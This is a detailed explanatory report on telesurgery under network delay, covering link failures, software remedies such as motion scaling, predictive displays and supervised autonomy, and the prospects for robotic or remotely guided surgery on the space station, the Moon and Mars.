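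The three-minute failure during the liver operation in Guiyang happened on a dedicated line whose delay normally varied by less than a millisecond. According to Liao and colleagues, an anaesthetist accidentally moved the network equipment and disconnected it. An alarm sounded, and the team at the bedside withdrew the instruments and prepared to take over. Engineers in the two cities found the fault over a video call on their phones. The researchers recommended having a network engineer at each end and, where possible, backup connections.

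A backup line helps only if the same accident can't cut both lines. If both cables had run through the box that the anaesthetist moved, the backup might have failed too. Wang and colleagues used networks from two different companies. The Kuwaiti hospital had fibre and 5G. During its first operation, the delay rose above 300 milliseconds for a second or two and the system switched to the backup, but the surgeon didn't notice. The team had scheduled the operations for times when the network was quiet, which isn't possible in an emergency.

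The backup connection also has to be fast enough for surgery. If a ship lost Starlink and switched to a geostationary link, the humanoid's delay would jump from 286 to 788 milliseconds, before adding any video delay, and the surgeon's timing for stopping a movement would suddenly be off. It would be safer to use the slower link to withdraw the instruments and talk to the bedside team than to keep operating.

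Lost data also causes more trouble on a link with a long delay. With a 4-millisecond round trip, the equipment can request a missing piece of the picture again and get it almost at once. Through a geostationary satellite, the replacement arrives more than half a second late, and the instrument may have moved by then. This may be why the Canadian researchers in Satellite Today's *Satellite Latency No Problem For Surgeons* (2007) worried more about capacity than delay. Their attempts failed on satellite links below 3 megabits per second, and they recommended at least 5.

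The surgeon also needs to be able to talk to the people beside the patient. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* reports that the sound during the European hysterectomy was so poor at times that the teams kept to essential instructions, and it warns that bedside assistants may have to manage without any contact with the surgeon. Ueda and colleagues put the conversation on a separate internet connection, a cheap precaution that can let a surgeon who has lost control of the robot still tell the bedside team what to do.

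The robot must be able to respond safely on its own if the link fails. In the satellite liver operations, the arms were designed to hold their position during a failure, and the 5G backup took over within 280 milliseconds. The humanoid would need more than that, because Liang and colleagues use a computer in the surgeon's console to run the program that keeps the instruments on their pivots. If that computer moved to another city with the surgeon, a dropout would also stop the corrections for the patient's breathing and the robot's drift. The engineers would have to run the program on a computer beside the robot, then test the system by unplugging the cable.

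## Can software make up for the delay?

Software can reduce the harm from a delay, though it can't make the signal travel faster. A program can shrink the surgeon's movements, draw the instruments at their predicted positions, or carry out part of the operation while the surgeon supervises. In a training exercise with a 750-millisecond delay, shrinking the movements removed almost half of the errors that the delay had added. Drawing the predicted positions made people faster but no more accurate. An autonomous robot could in principle cope with much longer delays, but the best-known system for gallbladder surgery has worked only on organs from dead pigs.

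Yip's laboratory did much of this research, starting years before it brought a humanoid to the operating table.

### Making the instrument move less than the hand

Surgical robots already scale down the surgeon's movements. On the da Vinci Research Kit the default scale is 0.2, so moving the hand 10 mm moves the instrument's tip 2 mm. Motion scaling lowers the scale when there is a delay. If the hand moves at 10 cm per second and the picture is 750 milliseconds late, a surgeon who stops on seeing the tip reach its target will overshoot by 15 mm at a scale of 0.2, but by 7.5 mm at 0.1. But at 0.1 the hand has to travel twice as far to move the tip the same distance, and the surgeon has to press the pedal more often to disconnect the hand from the instrument and reposition it.

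*Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (Richter, Orosco and Yip, 2019) describes an experiment in which 17 people moved rings between pegs with a da Vinci surgical robot, first without delay and then with a round-trip delay of 750 milliseconds. The experiment compared three fixed ratios of instrument movement to hand movement with two that changed during the movement. One ratio rose with the speed of the hand, as it does with a computer mouse, because people tend to slow down when they need precision. The other fell as the instrument came close to a peg. Penalties for mistakes ranged from one point for touching a peg to 20 for knocking one down.

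| Scale | Penalty points, no delay | Penalty points, 750 ms | Time, no delay | Time, 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 40 s | 106 s |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 44 s | 93 s |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 73 s | 131 s |
| Lower near pegs | 6.1 | 12.3 | 60 s | 116 s |
| Higher when the hand is fast | 4.8 | 9.3 | 53 s | 113 s |

The speed-based scale gave the best balance between accuracy and time. Under delay, people using it collected 29 per cent fewer penalty points than at the default scale of 0.2, but took 22 per cent longer. They still collected about twice as many penalty points as they did at the default scale with no delay, and took two and a half times as long.

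The researchers also report that 16 of the 17 people made their fewest errors with one of the new settings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five settings were new, so about ten people would be expected to do this by chance.

The motion scale that decreased near the pegs did worse because people passed the rings between instruments in open space, where the program did not slow their movements. They dropped seven rings during these hand-offs, compared with two at the fixed scale of 0.1. In a patient, such a program would also need an accurate map of soft, moving tissue, which the speed-based scale does not require.

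*Compensatory motion scaling for time-delayed robotic surgery* (Orosco, Lurie and colleagues, 2021) tested delays of 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds in another ring exercise. Task times and errors rose significantly at 500 and 750. Smaller motion scales, which make the instruments move less for a given hand movement, reduced the errors at 750. Orosco and co-author Richter declared a pending patent on the method, so they had a stake in the result.

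### From the training board to live pigs

Yip's group then tried motion scaling on living tissue. *From Bench to Bedside* (Richter, Funk and colleagues, 2021) describes a surgeon removing neck muscles, the thymus and the thyroid from two pigs with a simulated round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds. Removing the two muscles and the thymus on one side took about 30 minutes at a fixed scale of 0.3, 51 minutes at 0.15, and 27 minutes with a speed-based scale. The instruments also travelled over a third less with the speed-based scale than at 0.3. The bedside assistant saw many uncontrolled movements at 0.3, and the surgeon found the slow 0.15 setting frustrating.

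The surgeon used each setting only once under delay and used the speed-based scale last, after doing the same steps three times. Practice could therefore explain much of its advantage. A low fixed scale probably does add time, though, because 0.15 was so slow even though the surgeon had already practiced at 0.3.

The best scale also differed between people in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025), in which ten people clicked on targets with a mouse at delays of up to 750 milliseconds. The best scale generally fell as the delay grew, and it fell further when the researchers gave more weight to accuracy than to speed. An engineer therefore has to decide how much extra time a safer movement is worth before choosing a scale.

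Lim and colleagues repeated the test on a da Vinci Research Kit with delays of 200 and 500 milliseconds and measured how hard people pushed on the pegboard. Smaller scales reduced the force, but the longer delay did not significantly increase it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from gentler movement in general and have little to do with delay.

A group outside San Diego has tried to tailor the scale more closely. Jiang and Chua (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, measured how far 20 people reached with and without a delay, for different distances and directions, and divided one by the other:

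personal scale = average reach without delay / average reach with delay

Someone who reaches 20 mm without a delay and 25 mm with one would get a scale of 0.8, applied on top of the robot's usual scale. In a simulator with delays of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds, this scaling improved the main measures by up to 20 to 25 per cent. On average, people needed no reduction in scale at 100 milliseconds.

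The benefit was smaller when the researchers tested a real robot at delays of 250 and 400 milliseconds. Movements were smoother and straighter, but people did not finish closer to the target, and at 250 milliseconds they finished further from it. Personal scales had no consistent advantage over one average scale for everyone. The unassisted trials came first here too, so practice may have made the software look more effective than it was. The 2019 ring experiment is better evidence because its participants tried the settings in random order.

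Motion scaling doesn't let the surgeon see a sudden bleed any sooner, and it slows the instruments needed to control the bleeding. It also leaves out rotation, so a surgeon could still overshoot when turning a needle. Yip's group kept the instrument's rotation matched to the hand's because people find a mismatch confusing, and Jiang and Chua locked the wrist.

A smaller scale shrinks the surgeon's overshoot but not the humanoid's own errors. At a scale of 0.1, a 10 mm hand movement should move the tip 1 mm, which is less than the 1.30 mm the humanoid's instrument strayed when following straight lines. Below some scale, the surgeon's corrections would be too small for the arm to make accurately.

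### Drawing the instruments ahead of the picture

The console receives the surgeon's commands immediately. A predictive display uses them to draw a ghostly copy of each instrument over the delayed video, where the real one will soon be. The surgeon can steer the copy without waiting for the real instrument to follow.

To put the copy in the right place, the program needs the camera's exact position relative to the robot's arms. In *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (Richter, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the program kept correcting its estimate of that position by finding the real instruments in the video. Even errors of less than a millimetre confused people when the instruments weren't moving, so the researchers made the copy invisible whenever it was within 5.3 mm of the instrument in the video.

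Seven novices and three surgeons moved rings between pegs with this display and a delay of one second. Their average time fell from 60.6 to 49.2 seconds, or 19 per cent. With no delay, they averaged 29.6 seconds. Their errors did not change significantly, which makes sense because the copy helps with long movements and disappears during the short, precise ones, when people make most of their mistakes. Everyone used the display last, so practice may account for part of the gain.

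The display predicts only the instruments. Tissue stretches when the surgeon pulls it, slips out of the jaws and bleeds when cut, and the program cannot calculate any of this from the surgeon's commands. Richter, Orosco and Yip argued in 2019 that nobody could track or predict tissue well enough to show a whole predicted scene. Lim and colleagues made the same objection in 2025.

Engineers have since begun to use AI models that generate video to predict the whole future view. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests ready-made models of this kind for driving vehicles remotely. Even realistic predictions would be risky in surgery. A model could show an intact artery during the half-second when the real one started to bleed, which would be more dangerous than showing the surgeon a delayed picture.

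*A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method for handling short breaks in the connection, using a simulated copy of the robot and the training board. When the link fails, the real robot stops and the surgeon continues with the simulated one, which is drawn over the frozen picture. When the link returns, the real robot repeats the stored movements at double speed. After a one-second break, it needs another second to catch up because the surgeon keeps moving in the meantime.

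Eight engineering students finished a peg exercise 23 per cent faster with this method than with controls that locked whenever the connection broke. The breaks lasted about 0.8 seconds and came after every 3.2 seconds of normal connection. The researchers designed the method for short breaks and fairly still scenes. They point out that the robot only makes movements that the surgeon made. In a patient, this offers limited reassurance, because the surgeon made those movements while looking at an old picture, and the tissue may have moved by the time the robot repeats them. Locking the controls seems safer if the connection breaks during dissection near an artery.

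### Sending goals instead of movements

Ferrell and Sheridan, who studied the move-and-wait habit in the 1960s, also proposed supervisory control as a way around it. The operator tells the robot what to achieve, and the robot uses its own sensors to decide how to move. The robot can then make corrections beside the patient, with no network delay. The surgical version is supervised autonomy, in which a surgeon approves a step, watches the robot carry it out and can stop it.

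This greatly reduces how often the delay matters. If a surgeon approved 17 tasks one by one over a geostationary link with a 632-millisecond delay, the waiting would add about 11 seconds to the operation. With direct control, every small correction could add the same delay.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford have come closest to this for gallbladder surgery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to control a da Vinci Research Kit. One part of the system takes the camera images and produces an instruction in plain English, either for the next task or for a small correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The other part turns that instruction into movements of the instruments.

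The system learned from about 18,000 demonstrations. The same recordings appear to be in *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset with about 20 hours of surgery on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, an average of about four seconds per demonstration. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the people recording the demonstrations also deliberately put the robot in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

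The researchers then tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed the task on all eight without human correction. It made mistakes, such as aiming a clip at both tubes instead of one, but then fixed them.

The 17 tasks cover only the clipping and cutting of the duct and artery. The system did not clear the tissue around them beforehand or peel the gallbladder off the liver afterwards. Some coverage, including the headline of *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025), made this sound like a whole operation, though the article itself correctly describes "a key portion" of it. The Robot Report says the team wants to extend the system to a complete operation.

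The San Diego humanoid did almost exactly the parts of the operation that the other result didn't cover, but a surgeon controlled it directly, so the two results combined would still not amount to an autonomous gallbladder removal.

### Why removed organs are an easier test

The system succeeded in all eight attempts, but eight is a small sample. A system that fails three times in ten would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Each step in a long operation must also be very reliable. If an operation has 17 tasks and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, about one operation in six would fail.

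Testing on removed organs avoids much of what makes surgery difficult. A removed gallbladder doesn't rise and fall with breathing, so the duct stays where the camera last recorded it. No blood flows through it either, so a badly placed clip has no immediate consequence. The system still worked well when the researchers put red dye on the tissue, which shows that it can cope with a change of colour. But real bleeding continues, can cover the artery completely, and forces somebody to decide whether to press, clip, or call for help.

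Unusual anatomy, such as ducts and arteries that run in unexpected places, is harder still to test. If one gallbladder in 100 had a particular variation, there would be a 71 per cent chance that none of the 34 gallbladders in the training data had it, and a 92 per cent chance that none of the eight test organs did. The system also started after the point where a surgeon would normally have identified the duct and artery, which is arguably the most important decision in the operation.

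Some evidence comes from live animals, but for a narrower job, stitching soft tissue. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes robots that did this and corrected themselves using cameras. It also says that most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy.

Newer work has moved towards robots that assist surgeons. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon stitches. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one surgeon carried out a simulated gallbladder operation with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants with different levels of experience. The assistant's jobs included lifting the liver out of the way.

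Such an assistant could help a distant surgeon because it would respond to its camera images without waiting for the network. But these tests used models, with the surgeon working alongside. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of studies up to March 2026, found that the evidence came from simulations, single tasks and a few clinical studies, and was too varied to combine statistically.

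### Could the software move to a humanoid?

Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on a humanoid with a delay. Liang and colleagues mention motion scaling and predictive displays only as existing remedies for delay, and they added no delay to their own experiments. The San Diego console does scale the surgeon's movements, and Richter, who led the early scaling studies, co-wrote *LapSurgie*.

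Yip hopes to reuse autonomous procedures across robots. He told Oitzman that he would like to take a procedure designed for the da Vinci and "basically copy and paste it, and now it works on a humanoid robot". He pointed out that researchers were already automating stitching in the 1990s, and wants to build on such work with software that doesn't depend on the type of robot.

The part of SRT-H that chooses instructions might transfer fairly well, since "move the left gripper closer" means the same thing on any robot with two grippers. The part that produces movements would be much harder to transfer. It learned how a da Vinci's instruments respond, partly from cameras near their tips, while the humanoid bends a different instrument by tilting its handle. SRT-H uses camera images to correct its movements as it works, so it might tolerate some inaccuracy, as a surgeon does. But it would have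 to correct for an arm that was off by about 10 mm when drawing a 40 mm circle.

The engineers would probably have to record new demonstrations on the humanoid. In the peg exercise, senior surgeons took three and a half times as long with it as with a da Vinci Xi. At that rate, the 20 hours of recordings would take 70 hours to make. The engineers would also need a clip applier that the humanoid can use. "Copy and paste" is a reasonable long-term aim, but today it would mean retraining and retesting most of the system.

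### How much delay could each method cover?

| Method | Longest delay tested | Plausible use |
|---|---|---|
| Motion scaling | 750 ms with rings, 500 ms in live pigs | Slow, planned dissection at about 200–750 ms |
| Predictive display | 1 second with rings | Larger movements at up to about 1 second |
| Simulated robot during a break | Breaks of about 0.8 seconds | Very short breaks, away from anything that moves or bleeds |
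| Supervised autonomy | None in the SRT-H tests | Several seconds, for steps the robot can finish safely alone |

With video included, the humanoid's total delay would be roughly 330 to 410 milliseconds over Starlink or the Shanghai–Kuwait cable. That is well inside the range where motion scaling has helped people using a da Vinci, so motion scaling would be the sensible method to try first. It is also cheap and keeps the surgeon in control of every movement.

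A geostationary satellite would bring the humanoid's delay to between 830 and 880 milliseconds. The longest delay in the scaling experiments was similar, at 750 milliseconds plus about 100 from the da Vinci's video equipment. At that delay, even with the best setting, people working on a board that did not move made twice as many errors as usual. The satellite liver operations in Beijing had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much their software helped.

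Supervised autonomy has no fixed maximum delay, but a longer delay makes it harder for the surgeon to stop the robot in time. If an instrument were moving at 1 cm per second and the surgeon took half a second to notice a mistake, it would travel about 11 mm before the order to stop arrived over a 632-millisecond link. With a ten-second delay, it could finish the cut, so somebody at the bedside would need a stop button. With delays of minutes, as on Mars, the distant surgeon could approve a plan but not supervise the movement.

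## What would surgery in space require, and what has been tried?

Nobody has operated on a person during a spaceflight, according to the review *Surgery in space*. Surgeons on Earth came closest in February 2024, when six of them used a small robot on the International Space Station to cut rubber bands. A real operation would also need an anaesthetic, a way to hold the patient still and contain the blood, and someone aboard who could finish it. How much a surgeon on Earth could help depends on where the spacecraft is.

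| | Space station | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip delay | about 0.5–0.85 s | at least 2.6 s | about 6–45 min |
| Return to a hospital | Capsule always docked | Journey of several days | Journey of many months |
| What a surgeon on Earth could do | Control a robot, with pauses | Advise the crew, or control a robot very slowly | Help plan the operation, but not react to it |

Khanna, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery for interplanetary space missions*, give a typical delay of 500 milliseconds to the station, and delays of 2.56 seconds to the Moon and 6 to 40 minutes to Mars. When Mars is furthest away, at about 400 million km, a radio signal takes nearly 45 minutes to get there and back.

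The station's delay is long because NASA relays its signals through satellites about 36,000 km up. The station itself orbits only about 400 km up, and a signal could travel that distance and back in less than 3 milliseconds. The relayed signals travel roughly as far as those in the liver operations in Beijing, which had a delay of 632 milliseconds. Surgeons have therefore already operated with about the delay they would face with a patient on the station, but nobody has operated on a patient with the delay to the Moon.

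### How likely is an emergency?

Khanna and colleagues cite an estimate that a crew of seven on a Mars mission would have one medical emergency every 2.4 years. The estimate applies the general population's rate, about one emergency per person every 17 years, to astronauts. The space station's record suggests that this rate is too high for people screened so carefully. At least three people have been aboard for most of its 25 years, so at that rate there would have been four or more emergencies, but NASA has evacuated only one crew. The comparison is rough because a crew can treat some emergencies without going home.

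NASA also keeps a list of the 100 medical conditions it considers most likely on a space mission, 27 of which might require surgery. Researchers used the list to simulate Mars missions with a crew of four. On a mission of standard length, there was a 29.4 per cent chance of an illness or injury that would have sent the patient straight home from a space station, and a 1.58 per cent chance of a death. On a faster mission, the chances were 6.3 and 0.57 per cent. Khanna and colleagues point out that the real risk of death is probably higher, because the simulations did not account for the crew being unable to turn back on the way to Mars.

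On the faster mission, kidney stones and dental abscesses were the surgical problems most likely to require evacuation, and stroke and appendicitis were the most likely to kill. On the longer mission, heavy bleeding from an injury was also among them. Doctors have considered removing the appendix or gallbladder before launch, but Khanna and colleagues found that the evidence doesn't support it. They give no separate estimates for a stay on the Moon.

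Some of these patients might avoid surgery. *Human Health during Space Travel* describes treating appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder with antibiotics, which usually works on Earth. It is less certain to work in space because spaceflight weakens the immune system and can make microbes more dangerous. If the drugs failed, the crew would have few ways to rescue the patient.

### Bringing the patient home

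The station's crew can treat minor problems and stabilise a patient for the journey home. They have an ultrasound scanner, local anaesthetic, stitches and basic surgical instruments, but no operating theatre. The engineers of Space Station Freedom, an earlier American design, planned one with an operating table, theatre lights and equipment for general anaesthesia. The plan lapsed once the design included a vehicle that could return the crew to Earth at any time.

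Weight is also a constraint. *Minimally Invasive Expeditionary Surgical Care Using Human-Inspired Robots* (Pantalos, Broderick and colleagues, 2018) records a meeting at which the astronaut and physician Mike Barratt put the station's entire medical load at 60 to 80 pounds (27 to 36 kg). The San Diego humanoid alone weighs about 35 kg.

NASA carried out its first medical evacuation from the station in January 2026. On 7 January, the astronaut Mike Fincke suddenly lost the ability to speak while eating dinner. *He suddenly couldn't speak in space* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the episode lasted about 20 minutes and that his crewmates used the ultrasound scanner while doctors on the ground advised them. NASA announced the next day that the crew would return early, and the capsule splashed down on 15 January.

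Officials did not consider the return an emergency, according to Spaceflight Now's *Crew-11 to cut mission short and return to Earth* (2026), so the eight days between the illness and the landing do not show how fast NASA could act. By late March, doctors still did not know what had caused the illness. Fincke said tests had ruled out a heart attack and a stroke, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An Astronaut's Sudden Inability to Speak Prompted the ISS's First Medical Evacuation*.

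NASA brought Fincke home because he needed medical imaging that the station did not have (Dinner, 2026, *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation*), so a surgical robot would not have helped him. Three healthy colleagues had to leave with him, leaving only three people aboard until a new crew launched on 13 February. A crew on the Moon might get a patient home in time if the illness developed slowly. On a Mars voyage, somebody would have to diagnose and treat the patient with whatever was on board.

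A crew on the space station can receive medical supplies from Earth, but a crew near Mars could not expect a delivery. Khanna and colleagues describe an astronaut on the station who developed a blood clot in a neck vein. The crew treated it with the one suitable drug on board until a cargo ship brought another.

### What weightlessness changes

In tests on animals in weightlessness, most of the blood stayed at the wound instead of floating around the cabin. Surface tension dominates in these conditions, so blood from a vein forms a dome that clings to the tissue. Blood from an artery can escape as a stream of droplets, but the edges of the wound usually break up the flow, and it forms domes too.

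Surgeons would still need to keep stray fluid out of the cabin. In experiments on rabbits, surgeons worked through sleeves in a canopy over the animal. They contained all the fluid with suction and a steady flow of air. A newer device is a clear, rigid dome that sits on the skin and fills with circulating saline. Raising the pressure of the saline can slow bleeding. In a test with mock bleeding on a short Virgin Galactic flight, the dome kept a stable pressure and cleared the view.

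Keyhole surgery avoids part of the problem because the belly holds the fluid. *Robot-assisted surgery in space* also emphasises this advantage. When surgeons tried keyhole surgery on pigs in weightlessness, the membrane that anchors the bowel pulled it back from the front of the belly, although they had expected it to float into the way. The belly also became rounder, which gave them more room. But blood sometimes spread over the organs in a sheet and hid them. Surgery inside the chest was harder because the lungs moved forward and blocked the view.

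The floating bowel is more dangerous when the doctor can't see it. In one procedure, a doctor pushes a needle through the wall of an uninflated belly to wash out and test the fluid inside. The researchers judged this unsafe in weightlessness because the bowel rises against the wall, where the needle could pierce it.

The surgeon, patient and instruments all need restraints, because a surgeon or robot that isn't fixed to something drifts backwards when pushing on tissue. With everyone strapped down, surgeons in simulated weightlessness stitched more slowly but almost as well as on the ground. In another test, ten surgeons opened a model torso and packed a hidden bleeding wound. They found the procedure harder overall in weightlessness but rated most steps as no different.

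Robots also get hot, and warm air does not rise in weightlessness, so heat lingers around the motors unless fans or metal parts carry it away. The San Diego humanoid sometimes overheated even in an ordinary room. An electric tool that seals blood vessels adds more heat, and Mark Campbell, a surgeon at the 2018 meeting, warned that the tool might interfere with the spacecraft's electronics.

General anaesthesia seems possible. Researchers have shown that a breathing tube can be inserted into the windpipe in weightlessness. But much of the evidence about drugs comes from volunteers who lay in bed with their heads tilted down, which imitates the shift of fluid towards the head in space. The common anaesthetic propofol behaved nearly as usual in these volunteers. In weightlessness, air bubbles in a drip bag do not rise to the top and can enter a vein, so somebody has to remove the air before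 launch.

Experts disagree about how sterile the operation would have to be. Campbell argued that clean conditions might be enough, since good air filters matter more than gravity. Another surgeon at the meeting pointed to acceptable infection rates after minor operations outside operating theatres, but those patients were on Earth. Khanna and colleagues report that weightlessness slows wound healing and affects the immune system, and that radiation and poor sleep add to the immune effects, so it would be risky to assume that an astronaut would do as well.

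Most of these difficulties arise on a space station or during the voyage, when people are weightless. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars a little over a third, so on either surface blood would fall and people could stand at an operating table. In simulated lunar gravity, a restrained surgeon found simple stitching no harder than on Earth.

### Operating in falling aircraft

Most of this evidence comes from parabolic flights, in which an aircraft climbs and then follows the curve of a thrown ball, making everything inside it weightless for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. That is long enough to test a stitch but not a whole operation. The second pig operation in San Diego took 32 minutes of console time, which would need about 77 weightless periods of 25 seconds, with periods of stronger-than-normal gravity between them.

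Longer experiments have used animals in orbit. On the 16-day Neurolab shuttle mission in 1998, astronauts opened the chests, bellies and skulls of anaesthetised rats inside a sealed workstation, according to *Surgery in the Next Space Missions*. Khanna and colleagues, who describe the animals as mice, report that weightlessness did not significantly affect the operators' dexterity. But the operators were a physician and a veterinarian who had trained for nearly two years, so the result is weak evidence about what an engineer with a few days of medical training could do.

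A surgical robot, the M7, has also flown on parabolic flights. It came from SRI International, the Californian institute from which the da Vinci's manufacturer emerged. A sensor measured the aircraft's acceleration, and the software added resistance to the surgeon's hand controls to compensate. Operators found that this helped them greatly with stitching while gravity was changing, but it made no difference during steady weightlessness. The compensation would therefore be more useful in a bumpy aircraft than on a spacecraft coasting to Mars.

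Campbell recalled at the 2018 meeting that the surgeons had not trained on the robot before the flight and "could not really evaluate" it for use in space. Lack of practice may also have affected a 2004 experiment on keyhole surgery by hand, in which 20 surgeons completed fewer of four basic tasks in weightlessness than on the ground. The researchers thought that more practice beforehand would have helped.

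### The Moon's delay, tested under the sea

NASA has tested remote surgery in Aquarius, a laboratory about 20 metres underwater off the coast of Florida. Crews live there for days or weeks on NEEMO (NASA Extreme Environment Mission Operations) missions. The laboratory is a reasonable stand-in for a spacecraft because it is cramped and hard to leave, but it does not reproduce weightlessness. *Evaluation of Teleoperated Surgical Robots in an Enclosed Undersea Environment* (Doarn, Anvari and colleagues, 2009) describes three robots tested on three of these missions.

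On NEEMO 7, surgeons in Canada mostly gave advice. With their help and a robot called AESOP, the crew carried out five procedures on simulated patients and a crew member, including removing a gallbladder and draining an abscess. The surgeons found they needed a strong connection and an agreed vocabulary. Standard surgical robots did not fit inside the laboratory.

NEEMO 9, in April 2006, came closer to telesurgery. The crew assembled a portable M7 robot from parts, and Mehran Anvari, who had run the remote service in Ontario, controlled it from Hamilton, about 2,400 km away. He stitched with it under a deliberate two-second delay, as Malik reported in *NASA's NEEMO 9* (2006). Khanna and colleagues give the longest delay as three seconds. Tying one knot took ten minutes.

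NASA's mission director told Medical Device Daily that it was "common knowledge" that such a task was impossible with delays above half a second. Anvari disproved that with his stitches, but each knot took ten minutes. At that speed, closing a wound with eight stitches would take 80 minutes, and a surgeon could not control serious bleeding.

The slowness comes from the move-and-wait habit that Ferrell studied. By his figures, a 30-second task with 20 corrections would take about 85 seconds over the bare link to the Moon. Tying a knot in soft thread takes many more corrections. The San Diego humanoid's own 156-millisecond delay would hardly matter next to the delay from the link.

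In NEEMO 12, a surgeon working with a delay of 0.5 to 1 second guided an ultrasound probe on the M7 robot until a simulated blood vessel came into view. The surgeon then selected the target, and the robot inserted the needle by itself. This simple form of supervised autonomy worked on a model whose vessel stayed still.

Barratt recalled that a proven robot failed during one NEEMO study and the researchers lost their results. He also doubted whether remote control would be wise even on the Moon, because crews can lose contact with Earth without warning. Khanna and colleagues go further and call telesurgery from Earth "impossible" anywhere beyond the space station. They are right about Mars, but their claim about the Moon is hard to reconcile with the NEEMO 9 experiment in their own review. It would be more accurate to say that telesurgery from Earth to the Moon is too slow to rely on.

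### Rubber bands on the space station

SpaceMIRA is a version of MIRA, a small surgical robot from the Nebraska company Virtual Incision. It looks like a large stick blender with two arms at one end, one holding a grasper and the other scissors, and a camera between them. On Earth, the arms and camera go into the patient's belly through a single opening. Surgeons at three hospitals had used MIRA in 30 operations before the FDA authorised it in February 2024, so unlike the San Diego humanoid, it was already a surgical product.

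The spaceMIRA robot weighs about 2 pounds (0.9 kg) and is about 30 inches (76 cm) long, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (2024). In NASA's *Robotic Surgery in Space* (2024), Shane Farritor, who led the robot's development, said he thought the Earth version was 22 inches long and that the team had shortened it by about three, which would make spaceMIRA about 19 inches (48 cm) long. The smaller figure is more plausible because the robot worked inside a locker the size of a microwave oven. The weight presumably excludes the locker's electronics and the surgeon's console, which stayed on Earth.

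The astronaut Loral O'Hara removed the packing foam, connected the power and data cables, and switched the robot on. It first performed programmed movements without a surgeon, so the team would have at least one result if the link failed. A few days later, on 10 February 2024, six surgeons took turns at a console in Lincoln, Nebraska.

The locker held ten rubber bands, stretched across metal panels to imitate tissue. The surgeons had to grip a band, pull it tight and cut it at the front and back, so 20 cuts were possible. Most surgeons made two or three. They had to avoid cutting any pieces loose, because floating debris could endanger the station.

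The university reported a measured delay of two-thirds to three-quarters of a second, while Ted Voloyiannis, one of the surgeons, gave a range of 0.65 to 0.85 seconds. He told NASA that 0.65 seconds felt "close to normal" but that at 0.85 he had to wait after each movement. He made much smaller movements than in ordinary surgery and judged depth by watching the instrument's shadow shrink as the instrument approached the band. The engineers also tried different motion scales.

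All six surgeons completed their tasks. This looks better than the simulator results of Perez and colleagues, in which few surgeons could finish their exercises with delays above 700 milliseconds. The most likely reason is that cutting a fixed band is easy and the surgeons could take their time. Neither the university nor NASA gives times or error counts for the session, so it is hard to say how much the delay affected the surgeons' speed or accuracy.

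The test showed that a surgical robot could survive a launch, work in weightlessness and follow commands from a surgeon on the ground with very little help from the crew. But it left out most of what makes an operation difficult. The bands didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the locker held the robot and its target in fixed positions. The scissors also lacked the electric current that MIRA uses on Earth to seal blood vessels. The result is encouraging for the station but not urgently useful, because a patient there can usually return to Earth. It is weak evidence about surgery on the Moon, where the delay is at least three times as long.

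### An earlier humanoid in orbit

NASA and General Motors built a humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, that went to the International Space Station in 2011, long before the San Diego experiments, and came back in 2018. It was meant mainly to take over chores such as cleaning and checking equipment. Its hands were made for human tools, and sensors in its joints limited how hard it could push on a person.

Its medical tests took place on the ground. A surgeon wearing virtual-reality goggles and gloves that gave a sense of touch controlled the robot as it held an ultrasound probe over a neck vein. The robot also helped place a breathing tube. Julia Badger, who presented the work at the 2018 meeting, said the robot could position the probe and insert the needle, but nobody yet knew how much more of the procedure it could do safely. Khanna and colleagues list three limitations: the robot's large hands,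 poor support at the base of the thumb, and the operator's incomplete control of the wrist and arm.

Delay made this robot much harder to control. A nearby operator could control it well enough to catch objects, but opening a soft fabric panel from a distance took four operators and a great deal of concentration. NASA's engineers responded by moving away from direct control, so that a person would choose an object and an action and the robot would work out the movements. Opening a panel is much simpler than dissecting a gallbladder, so this is an unpromising precedent for a remotely controlled humanoid surgeon in orbit.

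Barratt's more basic objection was that nobody had asked the people who used the station what they wanted such a robot to do. He also said that astronauts might not mind doing some of its jobs themselves. Rob Ambrose, another of the robot's developers, replied that most of the chores were unpopular.

### What the crew would have to do

For surgery on the Moon, advising a person there may work better than controlling a robot from Earth. That person sees the wound immediately and makes the small corrections, so the delay affects only the conversation. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned beginners to learn stitching from a remote instructor with either almost no delay or a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer over five stitches, though the gap had narrowed by the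 fifth. Their stitches were no worse, but the instructors found the work more demanding. The result applies to simple wounds, where a beginner can safely wait for an answer.

Near Mars, even advice would often come too late. If tying a knot took 100 corrections from Earth, the waiting alone would take 10 hours when Mars was closest and 75 hours when it was furthest away. One participant at the 2018 meeting pointed out that a crew would finish inserting a chest tube before any advice arrived. Before an operation, surgeons on Earth could study scans, help choose a treatment and prepare a rehearsal. During it, the crew would have only the software they had brought to help them.

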